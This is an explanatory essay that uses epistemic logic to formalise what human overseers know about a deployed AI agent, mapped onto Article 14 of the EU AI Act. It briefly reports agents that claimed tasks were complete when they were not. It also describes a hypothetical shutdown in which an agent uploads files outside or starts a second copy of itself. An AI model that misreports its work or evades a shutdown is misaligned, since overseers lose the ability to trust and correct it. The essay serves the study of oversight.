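# Epistemic logic as a specification language for what human overseers know about a deployed AI agent

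## Knowledge as truth in every situation an observer cannot rule out

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It adds a symbol for "knows" to ordinary logic, so that a sentence such as "the supervisor knows that the payment went through" can be written as a formula and evaluated as true or false in a mathematical model of the situation. Philosophers developed epistemic logic in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists and computer scientists took it up later, and computer scientists used it mainly to analyse networks in which each machine has only part of the information. People who oversee an AI agent are in a similar position, since each of them usually sees only part of what the agent does.

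Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle its correspondence. The agent is a program that reads files, writes messages and carries out tasks without a person approving each step. Company rules let it read private customer data or send data to outside addresses, but not both in the same task. Two employees monitor the agent. One sees only the log of file accesses, and the other sees only the log of outgoing traffic. After a complaint, someone asks what the two employees knew about a particular task. The answer depends on which possibilities each of them could not rule out from their own log.

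Logicians call any knower, human or machine, an "agent". In this example, "agent" refers only to the AI system, a, and the employees, h and s, are called overseers.

### Possible worlds and local states

Let x stand for "the agent has read private data in this task" and y for "the agent has sent data outside in this task". The behaviour is bad when both are true, so bad is short for x ∧ y, "x and y". A possible world is one way things could be, described as fully as the question requires. Here that means saying whether x and y are each true, which gives four possible worlds: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit is for x and the second for y, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false.

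An overseer's local state is all the information the overseer has at a given moment. Here h's local state is the value of x and s's is the value of y. Two worlds are indistinguishable to an overseer when the overseer has the same local state in both. So h cannot tell 00 from 01, or 10 from 11, while s cannot tell 00 from 10, or 01 from 11. The definition of knowledge then takes one line:

K_h φ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world that h cannot distinguish from w.

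The formula K_h φ means "overseer h knows φ", where φ can be any statement, including one about what someone else knows. The formula ¬K_h ¬φ ("h does not know that φ is false") means that h considers φ possible. The table below applies the definition to the four worlds.

| World | Behaviour | Worlds h cannot rule out | Worlds s cannot rule out | Does h know whether it is bad? | Does s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
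| 00 | not bad | 00, 01 | 00, 10 | knows it is not | knows it is not |
| 01 | not bad | 00, 01 | 01, 11 | knows it is not | does not know |
| 10 | not bad | 10, 11 | 00, 10 | does not know | knows it is not |
| 11 | bad | 10, 11 | 01, 11 | does not know | does not know |

At 11, where the agent has broken the rule, h knows x but does not know bad, because h cannot rule out 10, where the behaviour is acceptable. Likewise, s does not know bad, because s cannot rule out 01. K_h bad is true in no world. With the access log alone, h can sometimes establish that the agent kept the rule, but never that it broke it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) works through a model of the same shape with a single observer, a woman who can hear whether there is a hen in the yard but cannot detect a silent dog.

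*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) traces the formal study of knowledge to Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and the first book on it to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* of 1962. Hintikka proposed that a person knows φ when φ is true in every world compatible with what the person knows. Several logicians were building possible-worlds models of necessity and possibility in the same years, and Saul Kripke gave the models their present form in 1963. A Kripke structure consists of a set of worlds, a list of the basic facts true at each, and a relation for each observer that links a world to the worlds the observer considers possible there. Later work read this relation as linking worlds in which the observer has the same information, an interpretation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates at least as far back as Daniel Lehmann in 1984. Hintikka's own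 relation was not symmetric, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* points out, so a second world could be possible for an observer in the first without the first being possible for that observer in the second.

### Runs and points

An overseer's knowledge can change during a task, so Fagin and colleagues describe a system by its runs. A run is a complete history that assigns a global state to each of the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on. A global state lists the local state of every observer and the state of the environment, which covers everything else that matters. A point (r, m) is run r at time m, and points take the place of worlds. Overseer h knows φ at (r, m) if φ is true at every point (r′, m′), in any run of the system, where h has the same local state as at (r, m).

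In the example, the agent has done nothing at time 0. In the first step it either reads private data or does not, and in the second it either sends data outside or does not. This gives four runs, which at time 2 are at the four worlds of the table. At time 1 of the run in which the agent reads and then sends, if h can see a clock, h knows that the behaviour is not yet bad, because the agent has sent nothing by time 1 in any run. If instead the access log has no timestamps and h cannot otherwise tell how far the task has got, the log entry also fits time 2, including time 2 of this run, when the data has already left. In that case h does not know that the behaviour is not yet bad, even though the agent does the same thing in both cases.

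What an observer knows therefore depends on what the modeller includes in the local state, and Fagin and colleagues concede that this is hard to decide for people. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) sets out the main options for computers. The local state can be everything the observer has ever observed, so that nothing is forgotten, or only the current contents of memory, in which case different pasts can lead to the same state and the observer can lose knowledge. An overseer who sees only the last hour of a log and keeps no notes is close to the second case. The complete history distinguishes the most situations, so it is the right choice for showing that an overseer cannot know something about the agent's conduct, because no summary of the history can settle a question that the full history leaves open.

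### The S5 principles

Sameness of local state is what mathematicians call an equivalence relation. Every world is indistinguishable from itself. If h cannot tell w from v, h cannot tell v from w. And if h cannot tell w from v, or v from u, then h cannot tell w from u. Four principles about knowledge follow, known for historical reasons as part of the system S5:

- Truth: K_h φ → φ. Whatever h knows is true, because the actual world is always among the worlds h cannot rule out.
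- Closure under implication: (K_h φ ∧ K_h(φ → ψ)) → K_h ψ. If h knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then h knows ψ. Both premises hold at every open world, so ψ holds there as well.
- Positive introspection: K_h φ → K_h K_h φ. If h knows something, h knows that h knows it. At every open world h has the same local state, and so faces the same set of open worlds and knows the same things.
- Negative introspection: ¬K_h φ → K_h ¬K_h φ. If h does not know something, h knows that h does not know it, for the same reason.

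If φ is true at every world in the model, then K_h φ is also true at every world. In the example, both overseers therefore know what counts as bad, which logs exist and who reads which. This assumption about the company may be wrong. If h is unsure whether s looks at the traffic log at all, the model needs more worlds, including some in which s does not. Fagin and colleagues make the same point about a puzzle in which children look at one another's foreheads. If one child might be blind, the description of each world has to include whether that child is blind.

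Fagin and colleagues prove that every formula about the knowledge of individuals that is true in all models of this kind follows from these principles and propositional logic. They do not claim that S5 is the only correct account of knowledge, and they mention that philosophers have attacked negative introspection in particular. A modeller who wants to drop that principle can change the relation between worlds. The truth principle also depends on this relation, since it requires each world to be open from itself. Positive introspection requires that if a second world is open from a first and a third is open from the second, then the third is open from the first. Closure under implication is harder to avoid because it holds for any relation. It leads to logical omniscience, which means that a knower knows everything that follows from what they know. Hintikka (1989) granted in *Impossible possible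 worlds vindicated* that this is "obviously mistaken" as an assumption about people.

### Knowledge and belief

Philosophers usually distinguish knowledge from belief by the truth principle. Fagin and colleagues give the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. The son is drug-free in every world Fred considers possible. If the son does take drugs, the actual world is not one of those worlds, and Fred's belief is false. A standard logic of belief drops the truth principle, keeps closure and both kinds of introspection, and adds only that nobody believes a contradiction.

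An overseer can be in Fred's position. Suppose h is convinced, without evidence, that the agent never sends anything outside. Then h takes seriously only the worlds in which y is false. At world 11, h therefore considers only world 10 and wrongly believes that the behaviour is not bad. Nothing in h's local state reveals the mistake. The belief is consistent, h is aware of holding it, and if asked, h would probably say "I know".

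If the company then installs a filter that actually stops all outgoing data, worlds 01 and 11 can no longer occur, and the same belief, held by the same person reading the same log, becomes knowledge. Halpern and Moses let an observer hold any beliefs that depend only on what the observer has observed, and they count those beliefs as knowledge when they are true at every point of the system where the observer holds them. Whether an overseer knows something therefore depends partly on which runs the system can produce. An analyst who leaves out a possible run will credit the overseers with knowledge they do not have.

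### What the two overseers know together

At 11, neither overseer knows that the behaviour is bad, but h knows x, s knows y, and the breach is x and y together. Epistemic logic has separate operators for what a group knows.

Eφ, "everyone knows φ", is true when each member knows φ; for the two overseers it is K_h φ ∧ K_s φ. Dφ, "the group has distributed knowledge of φ", describes what the members would know if they pooled their information. It is true at w if φ is true at every world that no member can distinguish from w. At 11, h cannot rule out 10 or 11, and s cannot rule out 01 or 11. The only world that neither overseer can rule out is 11, and the behaviour there is bad, so D bad is true while K_h bad and K_s bad are both false.

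Halpern and Moses describe distributed knowledge as what someone with the whole group's view would know, even if no such person exists. They call the step from distributed knowledge to knowledge that some member has "fact discovery". Their example is the detection of deadlock, a state in which every machine in a network is waiting for another. In the company, h could phone s and truthfully say that the access log has an entry, and s would then know that the behaviour is bad.

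In world 00, the agent has neither read nor sent, and both overseers know that the behaviour is not bad, so E ¬bad is true. But h cannot rule out world 01, where s sees an outgoing transfer, cannot exclude 11, and so does not know that the behaviour is not bad. Since K_s ¬bad is false at a world h considers possible, K_h K_s ¬bad is false at 00, so h does not know that s knows. The same argument through world 10 shows that s does not know that h knows.

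Common knowledge, written Cφ, means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea in 1969 in a study of conventions. For a driver to be safe, all drivers must know what a red light means, and each must also know that the others know. Fagin and colleagues give a test that avoids the infinite series. Cφ is true at w if φ is true at every world that can be reached from w by a chain of steps, each between two worlds that at least one member of the group cannot tell apart. In the example, h cannot tell 00 from 01, and s cannot tell 01 from 11, where the behaviour is bad, so C ¬bad is false at 00. Such chains connect all four worlds, so the overseers have common knowledge only of what is true at all four, such as the fact that h can see whether x.

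Economists get the same results with notation from a 1976 paper by Robert Aumann. They divide the set of worlds into cells, one for each local state. The cells for h are {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and those for s are {00, 10} and {01, 11}. Intersecting the cells of h with those of s gives four cells of one world each, which determine distributed knowledge. Merging all cells that overlap gives one cell containing all four worlds, which determines common knowledge.

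Apart from the labels, this is the two-child version of a well-known puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if they are muddy themselves. With two muddy children, both answer "no" the first time and "yes" the second, even though both could already see that the father's opening remark was true. In the company, a manager with access to both logs could call h and s into a room in world 00 and tell them truthfully that the behaviour is not bad. Both already know this, but the announcement eliminates world 11 and every chain that led there, so ¬bad becomes common knowledge.

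The manager then asks whether either of them knows what the other's log contains, and both say no at the same moment. Now h can reason as follows. If s had seen a transfer, the announcement would have told s that there was no read, and s would have said yes. So there was no transfer. By the same reasoning s works out that there was no read, and each now knows that the actual world is 00. Had the manager told each of them privately, without the other noticing, neither would have learned anything, as Halpern and Moses observe of the children. (Messages are a much less dependable route to common knowledge than a remark made in a room, above all when they may fail to arrive.)

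Common knowledge of φ implies that everyone knows φ, which implies distributed knowledge of φ, which implies φ. Halpern and Moses note that these three group notions differ in a network of machines with separate memories, and coincide when the machines share one memory and have no other information. For h and s, the equivalent would be a single screen showing both logs. If both always read it, then at 11 they have common knowledge that the behaviour is bad.

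### A specification as a formula

A specification states what a system has to do. In epistemic logic it can be a formula, and the system meets it if the formula is true at every point of every run. In the example at time 2, the candidate specification bad → K_h bad, "if the behaviour is bad, h knows it", fails because it is false at 11. The formula bad → D bad holds at all four worlds. So does ¬bad → (K_h ¬bad ∨ K_s ¬bad), which means that whenever the agent has behaved acceptably, at least one overseer knows that it has. The company's arrangement also guarantees that when the behaviour is bad, no single overseer knows it.

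Fagin and colleagues distinguish run-based specifications from knowledge-based ones. "The agent never both reads private data and sends data outside" is run-based, because an inspector can check each run without looking at the others. A formula containing K cannot be checked this way, because what an overseer knows in one run depends on which other runs are possible. Suppose the agent's design changes so that it reads private data only when it is going to send something, which eliminates world 10. An entry in the access log now leaves only world 11 possible, so h knows that the behaviour is bad, and bad → K_h bad holds throughout. The run that used to violate this requirement now satisfies it, although the run itself has not changed.

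Removing runs can also break a requirement. The company might want s, who works for an outside contractor, never to learn whether the agent has read private data. With all four worlds in the model, s never learns this. If the agent sends data outside only after reading private data, then 01 disappears, and at 11 s can infer from the traffic log that x is true. This cannot happen with a run-based specification, because a system that meets one still meets it when some of its runs become impossible.

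Fagin and colleagues give the example of a sender that transmits a single bit, 0 or 1, over a line that sometimes loses messages, and repeats it until an acknowledgement comes back. One knowledge-based specification for this task is that the sender eventually knows that the receiver knows the bit, and stops sending once it knows this. (Formulas of this sort need further operators for "eventually" and "always".) The protocol meets the specification as long as the line does not lose messages forever. If the bit is instead fixed at 1 and this is common knowledge, the sender knows from the outset that the receiver knows the bit. The same protocol still transmits it, so reducing the set of runs in the system has made the protocol fail the specification.

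### Who does the ascribing

A claim of the form K_h φ is about h's information, not h's psychology, and it can be true of an overseer who has never thought about φ. The textbook ascribes knowledge even to wires. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this an "external, information-based notion" of knowledge and warn that its properties depend, sometimes in subtle ways, on assumptions about the system. An analyst outside the system works out which runs are possible and what information each observer has, and then ascribes knowledge. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, give that role to the system's designer and add that the knower need not compute anything.

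This definition can sound odd when the knower is a person. If the analyst counts the whole access log as part of h's local state, then h knows x even on a day when h has not opened the log. The analyst can instead limit the local state to the entries h has looked at, which is probably the better model for most questions about responsibility. Even then, K_h φ means only that φ follows from those entries, whether or not h has drawn the conclusion.

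Finding that h lacks knowledge is therefore more informative than finding that h has it. If K_h bad is false at 11, no amount of care or intelligence will let h establish the breach from the access log, so the company has to change what h sees or what the agent can do. If K_h bad is true, the log contains enough information, but it is still an open question whether a person reading it would notice the breach in the time available.

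## What laws and guidance require overseers to know, written as formulas

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk class includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reports that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. The correspondence agent in the example would probably be high-risk only if the company used it for something like sorting job applications, but the formulas are the same either way.

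Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so in July 2026 the EU postponed it by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

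### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Paragraph 4 of the article lists five things that overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads this as a standard of capability, under which the overseer must be able to override the system and not merely be present. K_h is a fair match for the parts that concern knowledge, since it also describes what h is in a position to know.

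Point (a) begins with the system's "relevant capacities and limitations". Suppose the correspondence agent often misreads account numbers in scanned letters. Let c mean "this letter is a scan" and rel mean "the agent's output is reliable here". Understanding this limitation means knowing a conditional, K_h(c → ¬rel), and a full translation would contain one such formula for each relevant limitation. This helps only if h can also tell which letters are scans. If h also knows c, closure under implication gives K_h ¬rel, though a tired person may fail to draw the conclusion.

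Point (a) also requires that overseers can monitor the system "in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The obvious translation is bad → K_h bad, which fails in the company at world 11. If this requirement, known as adequacy, holds at every world, then h always knows whether the behaviour is bad or acceptable, which few real monitoring arrangements could achieve. The proof starts from a world w where the behaviour is acceptable. Suppose that at w, h could not rule out some world v where it is bad. By adequacy, h would know at v that the behaviour is bad, so it would be bad at every world h cannot distinguish from v. That includes w, where it is acceptable, which is a contradiction. So at w, h can rule out every bad world and knows that the behaviour is acceptable.

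A weaker version, bad → ¬K_h ¬bad, might require only that h never knows bad behaviour to be acceptable, which is true of everyone because nobody can know something false. A more useful version is bad → K_h t, where t is some visible warning sign. In the example, the access log is enough if t is x, since h knows about the read whenever the agent breaks the rule. The drawback is a false alarm in world 10, where h has to phone s to find out that nothing went outside. The words "in view of detecting" fit either version.

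Under point (b), overseers must "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system's output, which psychologists call automation bias. As knowledge of a general fact about people, this awareness is easy to formalise and to achieve, perhaps with one training slide, but it is much harder to formalise as doubt about one's own judgement. Suppose the agent labels a hundred messages as safe to send and h, relying on the labels, believes of each one that it is safe. To take automation bias seriously, h has to consider it possible that one of these beliefs is false. The standard logic of belief rules this out. All hundred messages are safe in every world h considers possible, and by introspection h holds the same hundred beliefs in each of those worlds, so the beliefs are true in all of them. Modelling an overseer who has such doubts requires something more, such as degrees of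 confidence.

Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, nevertheless find point (b) out of place, because overseers are also subject to exhaustion, hindsight bias and other psychological hazards, yet the Act lists only automation bias, among mostly technical and operational provisions.

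Point (c), interpreting output correctly, requires an overseer h to know what the output means, for example whether a score of 0.8 is a probability or a grade. The overseer also has to know whether the output is reliable in the case at hand, written K_h rel ∨ K_h ¬rel. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, cite a test of live agents in which some reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed that it was not. If h sees only the report, and the report would be the same whether or not the task was done, h does not know whether the agent has done it. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input, although understanding the input can matter just as much. For example, if the agent would produce the same output from a clear letter and an illegible one, h has to see the letter to satisfy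 the formula.

Point (d) requires that overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. K cannot express an ability, so a formula needs a further operator for what h can bring about. Some outputs, such as a message already sent, cannot be reversed. What h needs to know depends on how the override works. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, where nothing happens until a person approves, from a switch, where the system goes ahead unless a person intervenes. A careful overseer who does not know whether an action is acceptable can withhold approval at a gate, but with a switch the action goes ahead. A gate therefore requires "if h approves, h knows that the action is acceptable", and a switch requires bad → K_h bad, early enough for h to act. Baum and Laux take Article 14 to require a switch and a person who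 is prepared to use it.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If m stands for "the match is correct", the nearest formula is act → (K_h m ∧ K_s m), which is the same as act → E m. Distributed knowledge would be too weak, because h could check only the face and s only the location, and neither could confirm the match. Common knowledge would be stronger than the rule requires. The formula is stricter than the law in one respect, because two people can separately verify a match and both be wrong. The rule does not bind police, migration, border control or asylum authorities where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

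### Knowing that some action works and knowing which one

Point (e) requires that overseers can intervene, or halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. It is easy to state wrongly what h has to know for this. Suppose a warning tells h that private data is leaving the company, either by email or through a shared folder, and h cannot tell which. Closing the email account stops the leak in one case, closing the folder stops it in the other, and h has time for only one of them. Let works(e) mean that action e, taken now, would stop the leak, and let ∃e mean "there is an action e such that". The order of ∃e and K_h then makes a difference:

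- K_h ∃e works(e): h knows that some action works. This is true, because in each of the two worlds one of the actions does.
- ∃e K_h works(e): there is an action that h knows to work. This is false, because neither action works in both worlds.

The formula ∃e K_h works(e) implies K_h ∃e works(e), but the example shows that the converse fails. Only the knowledge described by ∃e K_h works(e) is enough for h to know what to do in an emergency. Philosophers call this knowledge *de re*, about a particular thing, and call K_h ∃e works(e) knowledge *de dicto*.

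Logicians who study games with hidden information build this distinction into their definition of a strategy, which must prescribe the same move in any two situations that the player cannot tell apart. "Close whichever channel is leaking" would work in both worlds, but it fails this test, so h cannot follow it. "Look up the channel, then close it" passes because its first step is the same in both worlds and lets h tell them apart. Whether that plan works depends on how long the lookup takes. The variable e must also range only over actions described in a way that h can act on, such as pressing a particular button. If e could stand for "whatever stops the leak", every overseer would know an action that works.

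With a stop button, the provider tries to supply one action that works in every world. If the button closes both channels, h does not need to know which one is leaking. But the halt also has to be safe. Suppose h cannot rule out that the agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database and that stopping it then would lose some of them. Then the button does not halt the system safely in every world h considers possible. Unless some other control works in all those worlds, there is no action that h knows will work, even though h can see the button. The provider could fix this by making the button safe during transfers or by showing h what the agent is doing.

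### Conditions other than knowledge

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation, which includes knowing an action that would reduce the risk. That is the *de re* version, so the condition becomes risk → (K_h risk ∧ ∃e K_h works(e)). The formula omits "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues keep vague on purpose because some settings call for more knowledge than others. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

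An overseer has causal power if they can make a relevant difference, which someone with a broken stop button cannot. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow through. A person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose it because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Overseers with fitting intentions want to reduce the risk. Someone could have all the knowledge in the formula and still lack these intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the counterexample of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly.

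Two overseers at identical screens count as knowing the same things, even if one is asleep. An analyst can account for attention by counting only what h has looked at, but must then find out where h looks. Differences in competence are also lost, insofar as competence means drawing conclusions, because logical omniscience makes every overseer know all the consequences of what they know. Willingness needs a separate premise that if h knows there is a risk and knows that e works, then h does e. No log can guarantee that this premise holds, and workplace rules can undermine it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may hold back when they doubt they could justify the override.

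Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, since it regulates what people do, though its fines give companies a reason to take care.

### Which facts, how soon and in which worlds

Before anyone can check these formulas, someone has to make several choices that the sources leave open.

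| Requirement | Formula | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a), limitations | K_h(c → ¬rel) for each limitation | Which limitations are relevant |
| 14(4)(a), detection | bad → K_h bad, or bad → K_h t | What is bad, and how long h may take |
| 14(4)(b), automation bias | None for doubt about one's own judgement | How to measure over-reliance |
| 14(4)(c), interpretation | K_h rel ∨ K_h ¬rel | How accurate reliable output has to be |
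| 14(4)(d), override | Ability to override; for a switch, also bad → K_h bad | Which effects h must be able to reverse |
| 14(4)(e), stopping | ∃e K_h works(e) | What a safe state is |
| 14(5), two people | act → (K_h m ∧ K_s m) | How independent the two checks must be |
| Epistemic access | risk → (K_h risk ∧ ∃e K_h works(e)) | How much knowledge is sufficient |
| Causal power, self-control, fitting intentions | None in terms of knowledge alone | How to test for them |

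In the company, the rule about private data defines what counts as bad. But Article 14 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, some of which have no agreed test. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Until someone picks a definition, the question of whether h knows that a decision is unfair has no clear answer.

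Article 14 sets no deadline for detection. An overseer who reads the log every Friday could satisfy a version of bad → K_h bad that allows a week's delay. Baum and Laux point out that such a review can improve only later decisions, because the reviewed decision has already taken effect. A usable formula has to state the permitted delay, and a sensible limit would be the time left before the harm becomes irreversible.

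Paragraph 2 partly settles which possible worlds the model should include. It covers risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose "or under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the model should include at least the runs that could follow from either. The phrase "unexpected performance" in point (a) makes the choice of worlds harder. If a provider models only the behaviour it expects, unexpected performance occurs in no world, and every overseer trivially knows that there is none. The system then passes because of what the model omits. A model that includes every conceivable behaviour would instead leave overseers knowing almost nothing, and every system would fail. The Act requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the right set of worlds will probably differ from case to case.

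### Checklists, experiments and formulas

Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing whether a company complies with Article 14. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained on the system's limitations and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is simple, and auditors already work this way in other fields. But a company can tick every item and still have an overseer who misses errors, and there is no clear point at which to stop adding items, which could even include the maximum length of a shift. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, similarly argues that regulators can see whether a company has assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person could step in.

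The alternative to a checklist is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record which faulty outputs they notice and correctly override. This tests overseers' attention and competence as well as the information they have. However, it is expensive and requires people with experience of human-subject research, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the experiment when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using experiments where a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

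A formal statement helps most with that last problem, because a company that writes down in advance what is bad, the permitted delay and the set of runs cannot quietly adjust them after an accident. It also makes sense to check the formula before running experiments. If h's information cannot reveal the bad behaviour, there is no point in recruiting participants to look for it. Designs that pass the check still need experiments, because people may not notice what the information reveals.

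However, building the model takes time and expertise, and the model does not help choose a definition of fairness. It also would not bind a court. Even compliance with an official technical standard creates only a presumption, and Sterz and colleagues expect courts to decide in each disputed case whether the oversight was effective.

### Conditions set before the agent acts

Some agents act too fast for anyone to review each step. Baum and colleagues describe a researcher whose AI secretary sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. The agent would be of little use if she had to approve every item. One compromise is to require a human decision only at defined points, based on how risky, sensitive or hard to reverse the action is, and to relax the requirement as the agent proves reliable. The overseer then needs to know that the actions reaching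 a checkpoint are acceptable, but does not need to know this about the others. Something other than the overseer has to recognise which actions to refer. A filter that has only the access log cannot follow the instruction "refer any task that breaks the rule", because the log is not enough to determine whether the agent has broken the rule.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge also write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh, and when it should hand a matter back. Afterwards the person inspects what happened and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. Baum and Laux illustrate it with emergency braking in a self-driving car. The braking happens too quickly for anyone to intervene, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand.

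Under real-time review, h needs to know at each moment whether the current action is acceptable. With an agenda, h needs to know at time 0 that the agent will hand the matter back whenever the next step would exceed its authority, written K_h G(limit → handover), where G means "at every time from now on". h no longer has to know about most individual messages, but must know how the agent will behave in circumstances that nobody has yet seen, which is usually harder to establish. Some facts emerge only during the task, such as whether a correspondent is who they claim to be. h cannot know these before deployment, and the agenda can only provide a trigger for them.

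Overseers get other knowledge from inspecting the agent's decisions afterwards. Over a week, the AI secretary might decline many meetings, each for a good reason, yet mostly turn away students who need supervision. The model of runs and points can represent this pattern as bad, because whether a point is bad can depend on the whole history up to it. But an overseer who judges each refusal separately and keeps no record may have the same local state after a good week as after a bad one. Baum and colleagues add that the researcher may not realise how much she minds the pattern until she sees it. This is harder to formalise, because overseers in the standard model know from the start what counts as bad, whereas here the definition changes after the inspection.

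Baum and colleagues list the ways such an arrangement can fail. The agenda may be incomplete, so that h may know the agent will respect its limits, but the limits are the wrong ones. The software may not turn the agenda into something the agent can follow, or the agent may not comply with it. In either case G(limit → handover) is false, and h only believed it. If nobody reads the records, the information never becomes part of h's local state. They concede that agendas and inspections can be done for show, satisfying regulators but changing nothing. They conclude that if developers cannot yet build high-risk agents that meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight, companies should wait before deploying them. They leave open whether deploying them anyway would also breach Article 14.

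## Proofs about acting on knowledge: approving, stopping and acting together

Workplace rules for overseers, such as "Approve a message only if it is safe to send", usually mention actions and not knowledge. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves that such a rule still requires the overseer to know certain things. When two people have to act together, the same proof leads to knowledge requirements that ordinary communication cannot meet.

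### Approving only what is safe

Moses's result, the knowledge of preconditions principle, is that if φ is true whenever i performs an action, then K_i φ is also true whenever i performs it. One of his examples is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with good credit. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away Alice, who has plenty of money, because if it paid her it would also pay a customer with an empty account about whom it has the same information. The bank's specification mentions only the state of the account, but the machine cannot meet it without knowing that state.

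The principle rests on two assumptions. First, φ must hold in every run in which i performs the action. Second, the action must be "conscious", which for Moses means only that i's local state determines whether i performs it, so if i has the same local state at two points, it acts at both or at neither. A machine that follows a fixed program meets this condition.

To prove this, suppose i acts at some point without knowing φ. By the definition of knowledge, φ is false at some point that i cannot distinguish from this one. Since i's local state is the same at both points, i also acts where φ is false. This contradicts the assumption that φ is true whenever i acts.

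For an approval step, this turns "approve only if the action is safe" into "approve only if you know that the action is safe". An overseer who ever approves without that knowledge will, in some possible run, approve something unsafe. Suppose the company requires approval for the correspondence agent's outgoing messages, and the agent finishes any reading before it asks to send. Sending is then safe if the agent has not read private data. Overseer h has the access log and knows whether the agent has read private data, so h can obey the rule and still approve harmless messages. Overseer s has only the traffic log, so if s ever approves a message, there is a run in which s approves one after the agent has read private data. Overseer s can therefore obey the rule only by approving nothing, and the company should either give the job to h or show s the access log.

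Moses points out that a designer must both get the information to whoever acts and make sure that they detect that they have it. The theorem covers only the first task. If a green tick appears only beside safe actions, an overseer who approves everything with a tick satisfies K_h safe, even without understanding what the tick means.

The second assumption is doubtful for people, who might approve a request in the morning and refuse an identical one in the evening. An analyst can add tiredness to the local state or treat the decision as partly random. With randomness, the conclusion still holds as long as the random part is independent of whether the action is safe, because an approval that happens in the safe case could then also happen in the unsafe one.

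### Acting at the same moment

Now suppose shutting the agent down takes two people in different buildings. Overseer h can revoke the agent's credentials, and s can cut its network access. If h acts first, the agent's error handling uploads its working files to an outside backup. If s acts first, a standby system starts a second copy of the agent elsewhere with the same credentials. So they must act at the same moment, and only after φ holds, where φ stands for "h has confirmed a fault". They communicate over a network that may lose messages.

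Halpern and Moses analyse a problem of this form, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978 and which they call the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hilltops will win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone, and their only messenger may fall into enemy hands. In the company's version, the exchange would go like this:

1. h sends s a message about the fault, and it arrives. Now K_s φ is true. But h does not know that the message arrived, so h cannot safely act.
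2. s sends an acknowledgement, and it arrives. Now K_h K_s φ is true. But s does not know that the acknowledgement arrived, and s knows that h will not act without it.
3. h acknowledges the acknowledgement, which makes K_s K_h K_s φ true. But h does not know that this message arrived.

Each message that arrives adds one level of "knows that the other knows". Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of levels is enough for the overseers to act together. With no messages delivered, s has not heard of the fault and does not act. Now suppose that k delivered messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so they act either way. Since the two always act together, the other person must also act either way. This means k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

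It follows that if h and s never act without first hearing from each other, a procedure that guarantees neither acts alone also guarantees neither ever acts. This holds even when the network delivers every message, because the overseers cannot rule out that it lost the last one.

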